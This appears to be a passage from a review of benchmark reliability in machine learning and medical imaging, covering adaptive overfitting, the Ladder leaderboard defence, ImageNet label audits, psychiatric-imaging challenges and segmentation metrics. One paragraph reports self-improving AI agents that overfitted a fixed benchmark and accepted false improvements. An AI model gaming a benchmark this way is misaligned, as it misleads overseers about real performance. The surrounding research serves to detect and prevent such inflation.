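Suppose researchers settle on *k* models before anyone looks at a test set of *n* cases. For one model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the test accuracy missing the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the *k* models misses by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the chance of failure that the researchers will accept, and solving for ε gives

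$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, every test score is within about 1 point of its true value if there are 50,000 test cases, but only within 16 points if there are 200. The number of models matters much less than the number of cases, because *k* is inside a logarithm. Testing a million models on 50,000 cases would raise the margin only to 1.3 points.

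The formula fails once people choose new models based on earlier scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how badly it can fail by describing an attack on a test with two possible answers per case. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses and keeps the roughly half that score at least 50%. These lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance. A majority vote among them for each case combines these small advantages into a list that scores well above 50%, although it would do no better than chance on new cases.

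The table shows the results of both calculations for test sets of different sizes. The last column gives the approximate score the attack would reach after 1,000 random submissions if the server reported every score exactly.

| Test cases | Margin for 1 fixed model | Margin for 1,000 fixed models | Score of the attack (true accuracy 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 22 points | 37 points | nearly 100% |
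| 200 | 10 points | 16 points | 89% |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 5 points | 65% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 points | 1 point | 53% |

Few researchers would cheat like this, but tuning a model against test scores also inflates them, only more slowly. Rounding the scores slightly does not stop the attack. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, and Blum and Hardt show that this is far too fine.

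Their remedy, the Ladder, changes what the server reports. When a submission beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, the server reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 a team's reported score can improve at most about 100 times, however often the team submits. From any other submission, the team learns only that it did not beat its previous best by more than the margin.

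Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

even if teams choose every submission in response to earlier scores. Under ordinary scoring, by contrast, the attack can push the error up in proportion to √(k/n). The guarantee is still loose. Ignoring a constant factor, 1,000 submissions give about 7 points for 50,000 cases and 39 points for 200, so it offers little comfort to anyone with 200 patients.

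Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. The ranking hardly changed, so the protection had little effect on honest entrants.

The simplest form of the Ladder assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A benchmark would therefore need 30 times as many test images if one team held 30 accounts, so checking identities is as important as limiting submissions.

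### New photographs for ImageNet

Recht and colleagues looked for adaptive overfitting by building a new ImageNet test set. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task as before. They chose 10,000 images, ten per class, and ran models from a decade of research on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for all the models. The model that did best on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

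The drop has three possible sources. Let *A* be a model's accuracy, *S* and *S′* the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* the populations of images from which they come:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first term is adaptive overfitting, the second is any difference between the two populations, and the third is chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about a point at most. Recht and colleagues separated the other two by comparing models. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so adaptive overfitting should have made them fall furthest. They found nearly the opposite:

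$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times A_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Each point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones. The order of the models barely changed, although the first-placed model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first. The last two kept their places.

The choice of images, however, had a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues measured each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class. Their main test set matched the selection frequencies of the old images. When they chose the ten photographs per class that workers selected most often, models scored about 2 points higher than on the old test set. Accuracy differed by about 14 points between the two new sets, although both came from the same pool and had correct labels.

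*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching itself was biased. Suppose seven out of ten workers accept a photograph. If it comes from raw search results, which include many poor examples, that score probably overestimates how often other workers would accept it. If it is already in ImageNet, it has passed an earlier filter, so the same score is more likely to be an underestimate. Matching the two kinds of photograph on this noisy measurement makes the new test set harder.

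Recht and colleagues measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image and got 85.2% for the old and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for the bias, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. The data can't show whether the remaining drop comes from other differences between the images or from adaptive overfitting. The replication also can't rule out that overfitting raised every model's original score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. ImageNet's scores may therefore be a few points too high, but its ranking of models held on the new images.

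### Evidence from competitions

Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner check of overfitting because both test sets come from the same population. Entrants see their scores on the public test cases during the contest, but their scores on the private cases decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had overfitted, public scores would have been higher than private ones.

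"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found that repeated submissions to Kaggle contests mostly didn't inflate scores on the public test set. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private test scores was usually within 2 percentage points in either direction, and the differences centred on zero. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest contests, one of which had over 35,000 submissions, the difference was about a point at most. Roelofs and colleagues did see more signs of overfitting when they looked for smaller effects, but not enough to change which submissions ranked near the top.

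Five contests had much larger gaps. In one, the public and private cases came from different populations. The other four had small test sets: one had 90 public cases, another had 209 private cases, a third had 100 private cases, and the last had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues set these contests aside as outliers, although they are the more relevant ones for medicine, and suggested at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

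The lack of overfitting may have several causes. Researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, because they publish a model only when it clearly beats the previous best. Models also resemble one another, and Miller (2022) proves in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that this gives extra protection. The formula above treats each of the *k* models as a separate chance of a lucky score, but models that get the same images wrong offer fewer such chances. Miller also rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark for answering questions about a text, and found no adaptive overfitting after more than five years of use.

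Arora and Zhang proposed another approach in 2021, which *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses. It measures how many bits it takes to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. At most 2¹⁰⁰ models have a 100-bit description, so that number can replace *k* in the formula, even if researchers found the model by trial and error. The margin is then 2.7 points for 50,000 test cases but 43 points for 200, so a short description does little to protect a small benchmark.

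Recent work on AI systems that improve themselves is less reassuring. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), agents repeatedly change themselves and keep the changes that score better on a fixed benchmark. Some of the selection methods overfitted, and one accepted 71 false improvements even with 10,000 test cases. REUSE, a method with statistical guarantees, had almost no gap between benchmark score and true performance. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that reporting only clear improvements protects a benchmark less when it has several criteria and users can weight them as they like. Medical segmentation benchmarks often report several tissue types and several metrics, so they are vulnerable to the same problem.

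### Fewer patients and public labels

ImageNet results held up under repeated testing partly because the validation set had 50,000 images. Medical test sets are far smaller. A typical test set in the review by Cwiek and colleagues has 39 people, which gives a margin of error of 22 points even for a single model fixed in advance. Counting scans, slices or voxels instead of people does not help, as the contest with seven people shows.

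The labels are also often public, as ADNI's are, so each group has to enforce its own rules. Readers have to trust, for example, that Wen and colleagues did not use their ADNI test set until the end. The next group to use data from the same participants will already know the published results.

Replacing an overused test set is much harder in medical imaging than it is for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues built new ImageNet test images using search results and online workers. A new Alzheimer's test set requires patients, scanner time and reliable diagnoses, which can take years of follow-up.

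A replacement test set can also repeat ImageNet's matching error. Suppose a hospital chooses new patients whose memory test scores match those of the old ones. If the new patients come from a generally healthier group, the low scorers are more likely to have had a bad day and would do better on a second test. The new test set would then contain milder illness than the old one, and models would seem to have got worse. The hospital could detect the error by giving the memory test twice, matching on one result and checking with the other.

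### A private second test set

Organisers can divide the test patients, as Kaggle does, into a public part for feedback during development and a private part for one final evaluation. If 200 patients were split into two parts of 100, the margin in the final evaluation would be 14 points for one model and 17 for ten finalists. The 17-point margin is about the same as the 16 points for 1,000 models on all 200 patients, but it remains valid however the finalists tuned their models on the public part, provided they never learned anything about the private part.

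A challenge to predict autism from MRI, with data from more than 2,000 people, used hidden test data in this way. Traut and colleagues (2022) report that 146 entrants submitted algorithms and that the ten best reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on unseen data. AUROC fell to 0.72 on data from people in another study, added after the challenge ended. The new people and scanners may explain that drop, so it is not a clean measure of overfitting. However, the organisers also saw models that did well in cross-validation on the supplied data but failed to generalise, even though entrants had an incentive to avoid this.

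### Software in containers

Withholding labels works less well for medical scans, because an entrant who has the test scans can ask a radiologist to label them. The entrant can also adjust a model to the scanners that produced the test scans, which may not be possible when a hospital first uses the model. Organisers can prevent both by withholding the scans too. Entrants then submit a container, which packages the model with the software it needs, and the organisers run it on their own computers.

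Kuijf and colleagues (2019) ran a challenge of this kind on white matter hyperintensities, bright patches common in older people's brain scans. They released 60 labelled scans from three scanners and tested 20 teams' containers on 110 hidden scans from five scanners, including two not in the training data. Only some methods worked well on the unfamiliar scanners. Entrants could not have tuned their methods to those two scanners because they never had the hidden scans.

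Containers make more work for organisers, who have to pay for the computing and deal with software that crashes. Entrants can't look at the cases their model got wrong, so it is harder to improve. Containers also don't stop adaptive overfitting, since an organiser who returns a score for every version still leaks information about the labels. They therefore need the same limits on submissions as a prediction server. Their big advantage is that organisers can keep the models and run them again, unchanged, on new patients whose data can't have influenced them.

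### Sending models to hospitals

Many hospitals can't share scans even with a benchmark's organisers. Federated evaluation sends the models to the hospitals instead, so the scans and labels stay there. Karargyris and colleagues (2023) built MedPerf, an open platform for this. The organisers define the task, the data preparation and the metrics, and put each in a container. A hospital prepares its scans with the supplied software, runs the models on its own computers, and checks the scores before it approves sending them back.

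The largest trial has been the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, which grew out of BraTS. Zenk and colleagues (2025) describe how its organisers evaluated tumour-outlining models at 32 institutions in several countries. The models generalised well on average, but the worst cases revealed failures specific to particular data. A central test set from a few hospitals could easily have missed these failures, and an average over all patients would have hidden them. (FeTS also compared ways of training a model across hospitals without pooling the scans, which is federated learning and a separate problem.)

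In federated evaluation, organisers can't inspect the scans, so they may not be able to tell whether a low score at one hospital comes from the model, faulty data preparation or the hospital's way of outlining tumours. Each hospital also needs suitable computers, staff time and permission to run outside software. A score from a hospital with ten patients is very noisy, and detailed scores from such a hospital reveal more about its individual labels than a single average over all hospitals.

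For a benchmark with a few hundred patients, combining these methods is probably the most practical plan. Entrants would develop models with published cross-validation folds and submit one container per verified team. The organisers would run each container once on a private test set and publish all the scores together. They could then send the same containers to new hospitals each year, adding new patients without having to collect a whole new test set at once.

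## Labels, and whether the answer is in the image

A benchmark compares every prediction with a label, and labels can fail in three ways. A wrong label names something that isn't there, such as "pier" on a photograph of a suspension bridge. An incomplete label is correct but leaves out other correct answers, such as "computer mouse" on a photograph of a desk that also has a keyboard and a mobile phone. An undetermined label is one that no model could work out from the image. For example, two children's brain scans might show no relevant difference even though only one child has a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

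Random wrong labels do little damage to a ranking. Suppose a test has two possible answers and a fraction η of its labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy *a* then scores, on average,

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta = \eta + a(1-2\eta)$$

because some of its mistakes match the wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 82% and 74%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks, and a perfect model scores only 90%. Systematic errors are more harmful, because a model can learn to repeat them and score higher for it.

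Undetermined labels limit accuracy even when every label is correct. If P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that an image *x* has the label *y*, the best possible accuracy is

$$a^{*} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_y P(y \mid x)\Big]$$

If 70% of the people with a certain kind of scan are patients, no model can be right about more than 70% of them. Checking the labels again would not help, but another kind of measurement might.

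### How ImageNet and Cityscapes checked their labels

ImageNet's organisers collected workers' votes on each image until the estimated chance that its label was right passed a fixed threshold. Russakovsky and colleagues then had a separate group of people check the images in 80 classes of mammals and vehicles, from the most general to the most specific. On average, 99.7% of the images were labelled correctly. The team also checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand and found five errors, so 99.7% of those labels were correct too.

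To label object locations, one worker drew a box around an object, a second checked it, and a third looked for objects without a box. Checking a box is much quicker than drawing one, so this cost less than having several people draw the same box and combining their answers. In a test on ten classes, 97.9% of images had a box around every object of the class, and 99.2% of the boxes were tight.

Cityscapes used its own annotators instead of online workers, and had two annotators independently label 30 of the images. Cordts and colleagues found that the two sets of labels gave 96% of pixels the same class. Annotators could mark unclear regions as "void", which the benchmark ignores in training and scoring. When pixels that either annotator had marked as void were excluded, agreement was 98%. The quick, rough outlines covered only 67.5% of the pixels in their images, but on images with both kinds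 of label, 97% of the roughly labelled pixels had the same class as in the careful version.

These figures show that the annotators were consistent, although two people with the same instructions can make the same mistake. Most pixels belong to large regions such as road and buildings, so 98% agreement could hide more disagreement about thin objects such as poles. Still, almost anyone can tell a car from a pavement in a daytime photograph, and annotators could label a region void when they couldn't tell what it was.

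### Later audits of ImageNet

ImageNet's 99.7% measures only how often people agree with a label when they see it on its own. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the instructions told workers to ignore other objects in the picture. Non-experts also couldn't be expected to distinguish the 24 breeds of terrier among the classes. If a search for one breed returned a picture of another, the workers would probably have accepted it.

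Several groups have since checked the 50,000 validation images by other methods. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels and asked people to review them. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used six models to propose labels for each image. If all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each proposed label, seeing up to eight at a time. The method could miss a wrong label if all six models agreed with it.

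The most thorough audit is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators studied related classes together, corrected misleading class names and drew boxes around the objects. They had to keep changing the rules, for example to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. At first they labelled every object they could find, but some were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from context, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. They settled on labelling only the objects that stand out at first sight. They used a reverse image search to identify one snake, labelled as a Saharan horned viper. The photograph came from a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake was a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to a non-expert.

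| Audit | Finding |
|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues | 0.3% of 1,500 test images had a wrong label |
| Northcutt and colleagues | At least 6% of validation images had a wrong label |
| Beyer and colleagues | 6% of validation images had no label that the raters accepted; 29% of relabelled images had several correct labels |
| Volkov and colleagues | 12% of validation labels were wrong; 33% of images had several correct labels; 4% showed no ImageNet class |

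Shankar and colleagues, cited by Freiesleben and Zezulka, estimate that about 20% of images have several plausible labels. The estimates vary because the audits measured different things. The later audits compared each label with the alternatives, and Volkov and colleagues also changed some of the class definitions, which probably made some acceptable labels wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the classes, reports that about 5% of images had no correct class, close to the 4% for the whole set.

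Some errors come from the list of classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook", which no annotator could reliably tell apart. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) also describes duplicate images and differences between the training and validation data.

The faults changed comparisons between models, because models can learn how the organisers collected the labels. A photograph found by searching for "desktop computer" usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label on about 30% of the "desktop computer" images. Two of the best models matched it on 71%. They had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet was likely to use, which raised their scores without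 making them better at recognising computers.

Beyer and colleagues also compared models' scores on the old and new labels. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point on the old labels went with 0.86 extra points on the new ones, but among the stronger half it went with only 0.51. By 2020, then, about half of each gain at the top of the ranking did not carry over to the better labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that small models sometimes overtook larger ones on the corrected images, and that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled images were slightly more common in the test.

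ImageNet's original labels put models that had not learned its labeling habits at a disadvantage. With the labels from Volkov and colleagues, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet and by 5% to 6% for multimodal large language models, which learn from text and images of many kinds. The new scoring accepts any of an image's correct labels, which helps every model, but that can't explain why the multimodal models gained so much more.

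Hiding the test labels does not prevent this problem, because the training labels come from the same procedure and share its quirks. Collecting new images in the same way doesn't prevent it either. Volkov and colleagues note that the replication by Recht and colleagues has ImageNet's structural faults at a similar rate, so its stable ranking of models is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Label errors are much more common in test sets made up of images that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, one such set, have a wrong label, or 44% after allowing for errors that its checks missed. A hospital that built a test set from the patients its current model misdiagnoses would run the same risk.

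### Labels in medical images

In many scans, experts can see a lesion but disagree about where it ends. When Menze and colleagues introduced the BraTS tumour benchmark in 2015, they reported Dice scores of 74% to 85% between experts outlining the same parts of a tumour. Dice is twice the volume two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. These scores can't be compared with the 98% agreement in Cityscapes, because that figure counts every pixel. If two experts each outline a lesion of 1,000 voxels in a brain of a million voxels, and their outlines share only 500, they agree on 99.9% of the brain but their Dice score is 50%.

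Disagreement between experts limits what a benchmark can measure. If experts agree with each other at 80%, a model that scores 85% against one expert may have learned that expert's style. Averaging several outlines gives a steadier reference, but it does not establish where the tumour ends. Annotators could mark the disputed edge as void, as in Cityscapes, but the edge may be the part a surgeon most needs to know about.

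Diagnostic labels often come from written reports, because specialists have no time to label hundreds of thousands of images. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe a typical error. A radiologist reporting on a follow-up scan may not repeat findings from earlier reports, so software that reads only the new report labels a sick patient as healthy. Such errors are systematic, because they mainly affect people with long-standing disease.

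An image can also reveal the label for the wrong reason, as with the chest drains described in the section on controlled heterogeneity. The label is correct and a model can predict it from the image, so an audit of the labels would not catch the problem. To catch it, organisers have to know whether each image was taken before or after treatment.

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ordinary training with ten methods designed to cope with wrong labels, using seven datasets ranging from X-rays to microscope slides. They added label errors to some of the datasets themselves. On PathMNIST, a set of about 107,000 images of bowel tissue in nine classes, ordinary training reached a peak accuracy of 94.4% with 20% random errors in the training labels and 93.8% with 50%. By the end of training with 50% errors, the model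 had memorised many of them and its accuracy had fallen to about 52%.

Plausible errors were harder to handle. When Ma and colleagues replaced labels with the classes a trained network was most likely to confuse with them, ordinary training reached only 76.6% when half the labels were wrong. DivideMix, a method that discards suspicious labels and treats those images as unlabelled, reached 92.3%. When 90% of the labels were wrong, no method reached 30%.

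Three of the datasets had real errors. In one, community health workers graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and a panel of experts supplied the correct grades. Another, CheXpert, has 224,316 chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from reports. Ma and colleagues found that existing methods did considerably worse on real errors, and they attribute part of the difficulty to imbalanced classes and differences between datasets. They also kept only the X-rays with a single finding, although patients often have several. This simplifies the comparison but brings back ImageNet's restriction of one label per image.

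The design's real-error datasets usefully combine training labels that take little effort to make with test labels that experts have checked. For example, eight radiologists labelled the CheXpert test set. Cityscapes similarly used its rough outlines only for training. Hospitals with little specialist time should probably use it on the test set first, since errors there affect every score.

### ADHD and autism

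Psychiatric diagnosis from brain scans is the hardest case, because doctors diagnose these conditions from behaviour, not scans. The first large test was the ADHD-200 competition of 2011. In *The ADHD-200 Consortium* (2012), the organisers report releasing resting-state functional MRI scans of 776 people aged 7 to 21, 285 of whom had ADHD. Entrants had to diagnose another 197 people as healthy or as having one of two types of ADHD. They earned one point for a correct diagnosis and half a point for recognising ADHD but naming the wrong type.

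Twenty-one teams entered the ADHD-200 competition, and their accuracy averaged 49.8%. *ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) reports that 94 of the 171 test subjects whose diagnoses later became public were healthy. Answering "healthy" every time would therefore have been right for about 55% of those subjects, which is better than the average entry. The organisers concluded that the entries did clearly better than chance, but they had put chance at 33% to 39%, which is too low a baseline. Accuracy was lower at hospitals that had supplied no training data (40.2%) than at the others (54.1%).

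The highest score in the ADHD-200 competition came from a model that used no images. Brown and colleagues, at the University of Alberta, trained a simple classifier on each person's age, sex, handedness, IQ scores and scanning site. It scored 124 of a possible 195 points, with 62.5% accuracy. The organisers decided that it fell outside the intended rules and gave first place to a team from Johns Hopkins University, which scored 119. The winning entry recognised 94% of the healthy people but only 21% of those with ADHD.

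The personal details helped because they differed between the two groups. In the training data, boys made up 79% of the ADHD group and 53% of the healthy group, and average IQ was 106 compared with 114. The site could help too, because among the 668 training subjects with good scans, those from Pittsburgh and from Washington University in St. Louis were all healthy. Brown and colleagues also tried several ways of using the scans, and none did as well as the personal details. Five points out of 195 is too small a lead to show that scans are worse than a questionnaire, but the result gives no sign that the scans added anything.

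The scans could even have been an indirect measure of the same details. The organisers mention the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack's worry that models might be detecting brain differences linked to sex or IQ instead of those linked to ADHD. A benchmark can show how much of a score comes from such details by publishing the score of a model that has only those details. The Cityscapes team did something similar when it gave every street scene the same prediction, the most common class at each position.

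The autism challenge described in the previous section had more data and stricter rules. In *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (2022), Traut, Heuer and colleagues split 2,117 people, 947 of them with autism, into 1,150 for training and 967 for a private test. The AUROC of 0.80 came from combining the ten best entries. Used for screening, the combination would find about 88% of people with autism and wrongly flag half of those without it. With a stricter threshold, it would wrongly flag only 3% but find only a quarter of the people with autism.

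Functional MRI alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, and anatomical scans alone gave 0.66. Adding age and sex to all the scans raised the score only to 0.80. This is more encouraging than the ADHD-200 result, but it doesn't settle Poldrack's question, since models can often predict a person's sex from a functional scan, so supplying it would add little. Traut and colleagues suspect that differences in IQ explain the lower score on the people added after the challenge.

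The organisers later found that 56 people in the private test, all from one hospital, were also in the public collection. After they removed these people from the analysis, the order of the ten best entries stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

Even so, 0.80 on a private test is stronger evidence than many higher figures. *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages* reports published accuracies of 60% to 90%, depending partly on sample size and testing method, and states that no reliable biomarker exists. The 2025 review *Leveraging AI-Driven Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Early Detection and Social Function Prediction* reports that many promising results from small studies have not been reproduced in new groups of people.

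### Human performance as a ceiling

Human accuracy on ImageNet shows that the answer is in the image. Russakovsky and colleagues had one person practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 test images, naming up to five classes for each. This person's error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A second person, with less practice, got 12% wrong on a smaller sample. These results gave researchers a rough target, which the 2015 winner beat with an error of 3.57%. Human error is an imperfect benchmark because it depends on practice and label quality, but it showed that a model with 25% error had plenty of room to improve.

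Radiologists can supply a similar target for outlining a tumour, but nobody can supply one for diagnosing a psychiatric disorder from a scan. Traut and colleagues cite a chance-corrected agreement of 95% between experts who distinguish autism from other developmental disorders. Those experts observe and interview people, so the figure shows that the label is fairly reliable, but not that it can be read from an MRI scan. Without a human result for comparison, a model's poor score could mean either that the model is at fault or that the scan lacks the information.

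### When a low score means that a label is unpredictable

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions for concluding from poor scores that nobody could do better. The models must be varied enough, and the data large enough, for the best model to come close to the optimum *a\**. The data must also include the features that matter, and the label must be a sensible measure of what researchers want to predict. If any of these conditions fails, there is another explanation for the low scores.

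They apply the conditions to the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which has nothing to do with images but is an unusually careful test. The organisers used a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years and asked entrants to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the household had gone without necessities. Models were scored with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

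where *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model gets 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0. The test used answers that were not yet public, and 160 teams submitted models. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent losing a job. Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complicated ones.

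The models were varied, so a poor choice of method is an unlikely explanation. The amount of data is a more serious concern, because the study had 12,942 features, about three for every family, and even a good method can struggle to find the useful ones. Missing features are another concern. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 children and their families, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than expected because people outside her immediate family gave her strong support, which the survey had not recorded. Other errors came from questions that were too coarse, and from events after the last interview that no survey could have included.

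Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They accept the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data researchers usually have are likely to be poor, especially for young people in disadvantaged groups. This conclusion is still useful to a government considering allocating help by algorithm.

The brain-imaging challenges satisfy the conditions less well. ADHD-200 had 776 training subjects, scans from many different machines and only 21 entries, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether ADHD is visible in the brain. The autism challenge had more entrants, but its organisers supplied a starting kit, and the ten best entries all used its method for turning a functional scan into a table of connections. Replacing the kit's map of 39 brain regions with one of 249 raised the kit's AUROC from 0.716 to 0.790, and the best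 entry reached 0.799. A common kit helps people take part, but it can also make the entries too similar to show what other approaches could do.

The autism challenge provides a useful test of sample size. When Traut and colleagues retrained the ten best entries on fewer people, accuracy fell, and it was still improving with sample size when they used all the data. They estimate that 10,000 people would bring the AUROC to 0.83. They take this as evidence that sample size is the main limit, though a gain of 0.03 from about nine times as much data is modest. The entrants also had only resting activity and the thickness, area and volume of brain regions to work with, and other kinds of scan might help more than extra people would.

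To make low scores informative, organisers could publish such a curve with the results, along with the score of a model that uses only personal details. If the curve is flat, and several quite different methods reach the same score without beating that model, the label probably can't be predicted from that kind of scan, at least in the people the benchmark covers.

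## Metrics, test-set size and real differences between methods

A metric scores a model's predictions, and the smaller the test set, the more that score can vary by chance. ImageNet had a simple metric and 100,000 test images, so a lead of one percentage point was very unlikely to be due to chance. Medical benchmarks often have a few dozen test patients and several reasonable metrics, and a different choice of patients or metric can change which method ranks first.

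### Accuracy and overlap

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's top prediction is the correct class, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among its top five predictions. ImageNet's organisers allowed five predictions because each photograph has only one label but may show several objects, and a model shouldn't be penalised for identifying an apple next to the labelled strawberry. In the early competitions they also used a hierarchical error, which gave a smaller penalty for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error.

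A diagnosis usually has too few possible answers for top-5 accuracy to make sense. Plain accuracy can mislead when one answer is more common than the others. In the ADHD-200 competition, for example, always answering "healthy" would have been more accurate than the average entry. AUROC avoids this problem because it is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5 whatever the proportion of patients.

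Segmentation metrics start from counts of pixels or voxels. For one class, true positives (TP) are the pixels that the model correctly assigns to it, false positives (FP) are those it wrongly assigns to it, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Neither Dice nor IoU counts correctly labelled background, which fills most of a brain scan. Dice equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so on a single scan the two metrics always rank outlines in the same order. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* points out that using both in a ranking adds no information. It also mentions an analysis of 138 challenges, in which the organisers of three had unknowingly ranked entrants by two versions of one metric.

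Mean IoU and mean Dice over several scans can rank two models differently. Suppose one model has an IoU of 0.50 on each of two scans, and another has 0.95 and 0.10. The second model has the higher mean IoU (0.525 against 0.50) but the lower mean Dice (0.58 against 0.67), because converting IoU to Dice raises mid-range scores the most.

For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues added up TP, FP and FN over the whole test set, calculated an IoU for each of the 19 classes, and averaged the classes. They noticed that this favours large objects. A nearby bus covers far more pixels than a distant pedestrian, so a model can miss the pedestrian at almost no cost. They therefore added an instance-weighted version for people and vehicles:

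$$\text{iIoU} = \frac{iTP}{iTP + FP + iFN}$$

iTP and iFN weight each pixel by the average object size in its class divided by the size of the object it belongs to. Suppose a test set has two cars, one of 9,900 pixels and one of 100, and a model finds all of the large car and none of the small one, with no false positives. The IoU is 99%. The average car has 5,000 pixels, so each car carries a total weight of 5,000, and the iIoU is 50%. False positives keep their ordinary weight, because a model that only labels pixels doesn't assign them to objects.

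The top network differed between IoU and iIoU in the Cityscapes paper's first comparison. The Dilated10 network had the best IoU, at 67.1% against 66.4% for Adelaide, but Adelaide led on iIoU by 46.7% to 42.0%. Halving the resolution of the correct labels and enlarging them again lowers IoU by less than three points but iIoU by more than seven. Cordts and colleagues kept IoU as the main metric and published both, so a reader interested in pedestrians can see which network finds them better.

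### Pooling pixels or averaging over patients

Lesions vary in size even more than cars do, so medical benchmarks have the same problem. For example, two models might each outline a 10,000-voxel lesion in one patient's scan and a 100-voxel lesion in another's.

| Model | Large lesion (TP, FP, FN) | IoU | Small lesion (TP, FP, FN) | IoU | Pooled IoU | Mean over patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
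| A | 9,000, 500, 1,000 | 0.857 | 0, 0, 100 | 0 | 0.849 | 0.429 |
| B | 8,500, 500, 1,500 | 0.810 | 80, 20, 20 | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.738 |

If the organisers pool all voxels, as Cityscapes did, model A wins by four points even though it missed one patient's disease entirely. If they calculate an IoU for each of the two patients and average them, model B wins by 31 points. Pooling measures how much of all the diseased tissue a model finds, while averaging over patients measures how well it does for a typical patient, which usually matters more to a hospital.

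*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) recommends calculating segmentation metrics per image and then averaging them, because pixels in the same image are highly correlated. Pooling pixels across images would count one patient's 10,000 voxels as 10,000 independent pieces of evidence.

Averaging Dice scores across patients is difficult when some patients have no lesion. For these patients, Dice is undefined (zero divided by zero) if the model correctly marks nothing, and 0 if it marks a single voxel by mistake. If organisers leave out the undefined cases, a model gets no credit for correctly marking nothing, but one wrong voxel still adds a score of 0 to its average. Organisers need to state a rule for such scans in advance or score lesion detection separately.

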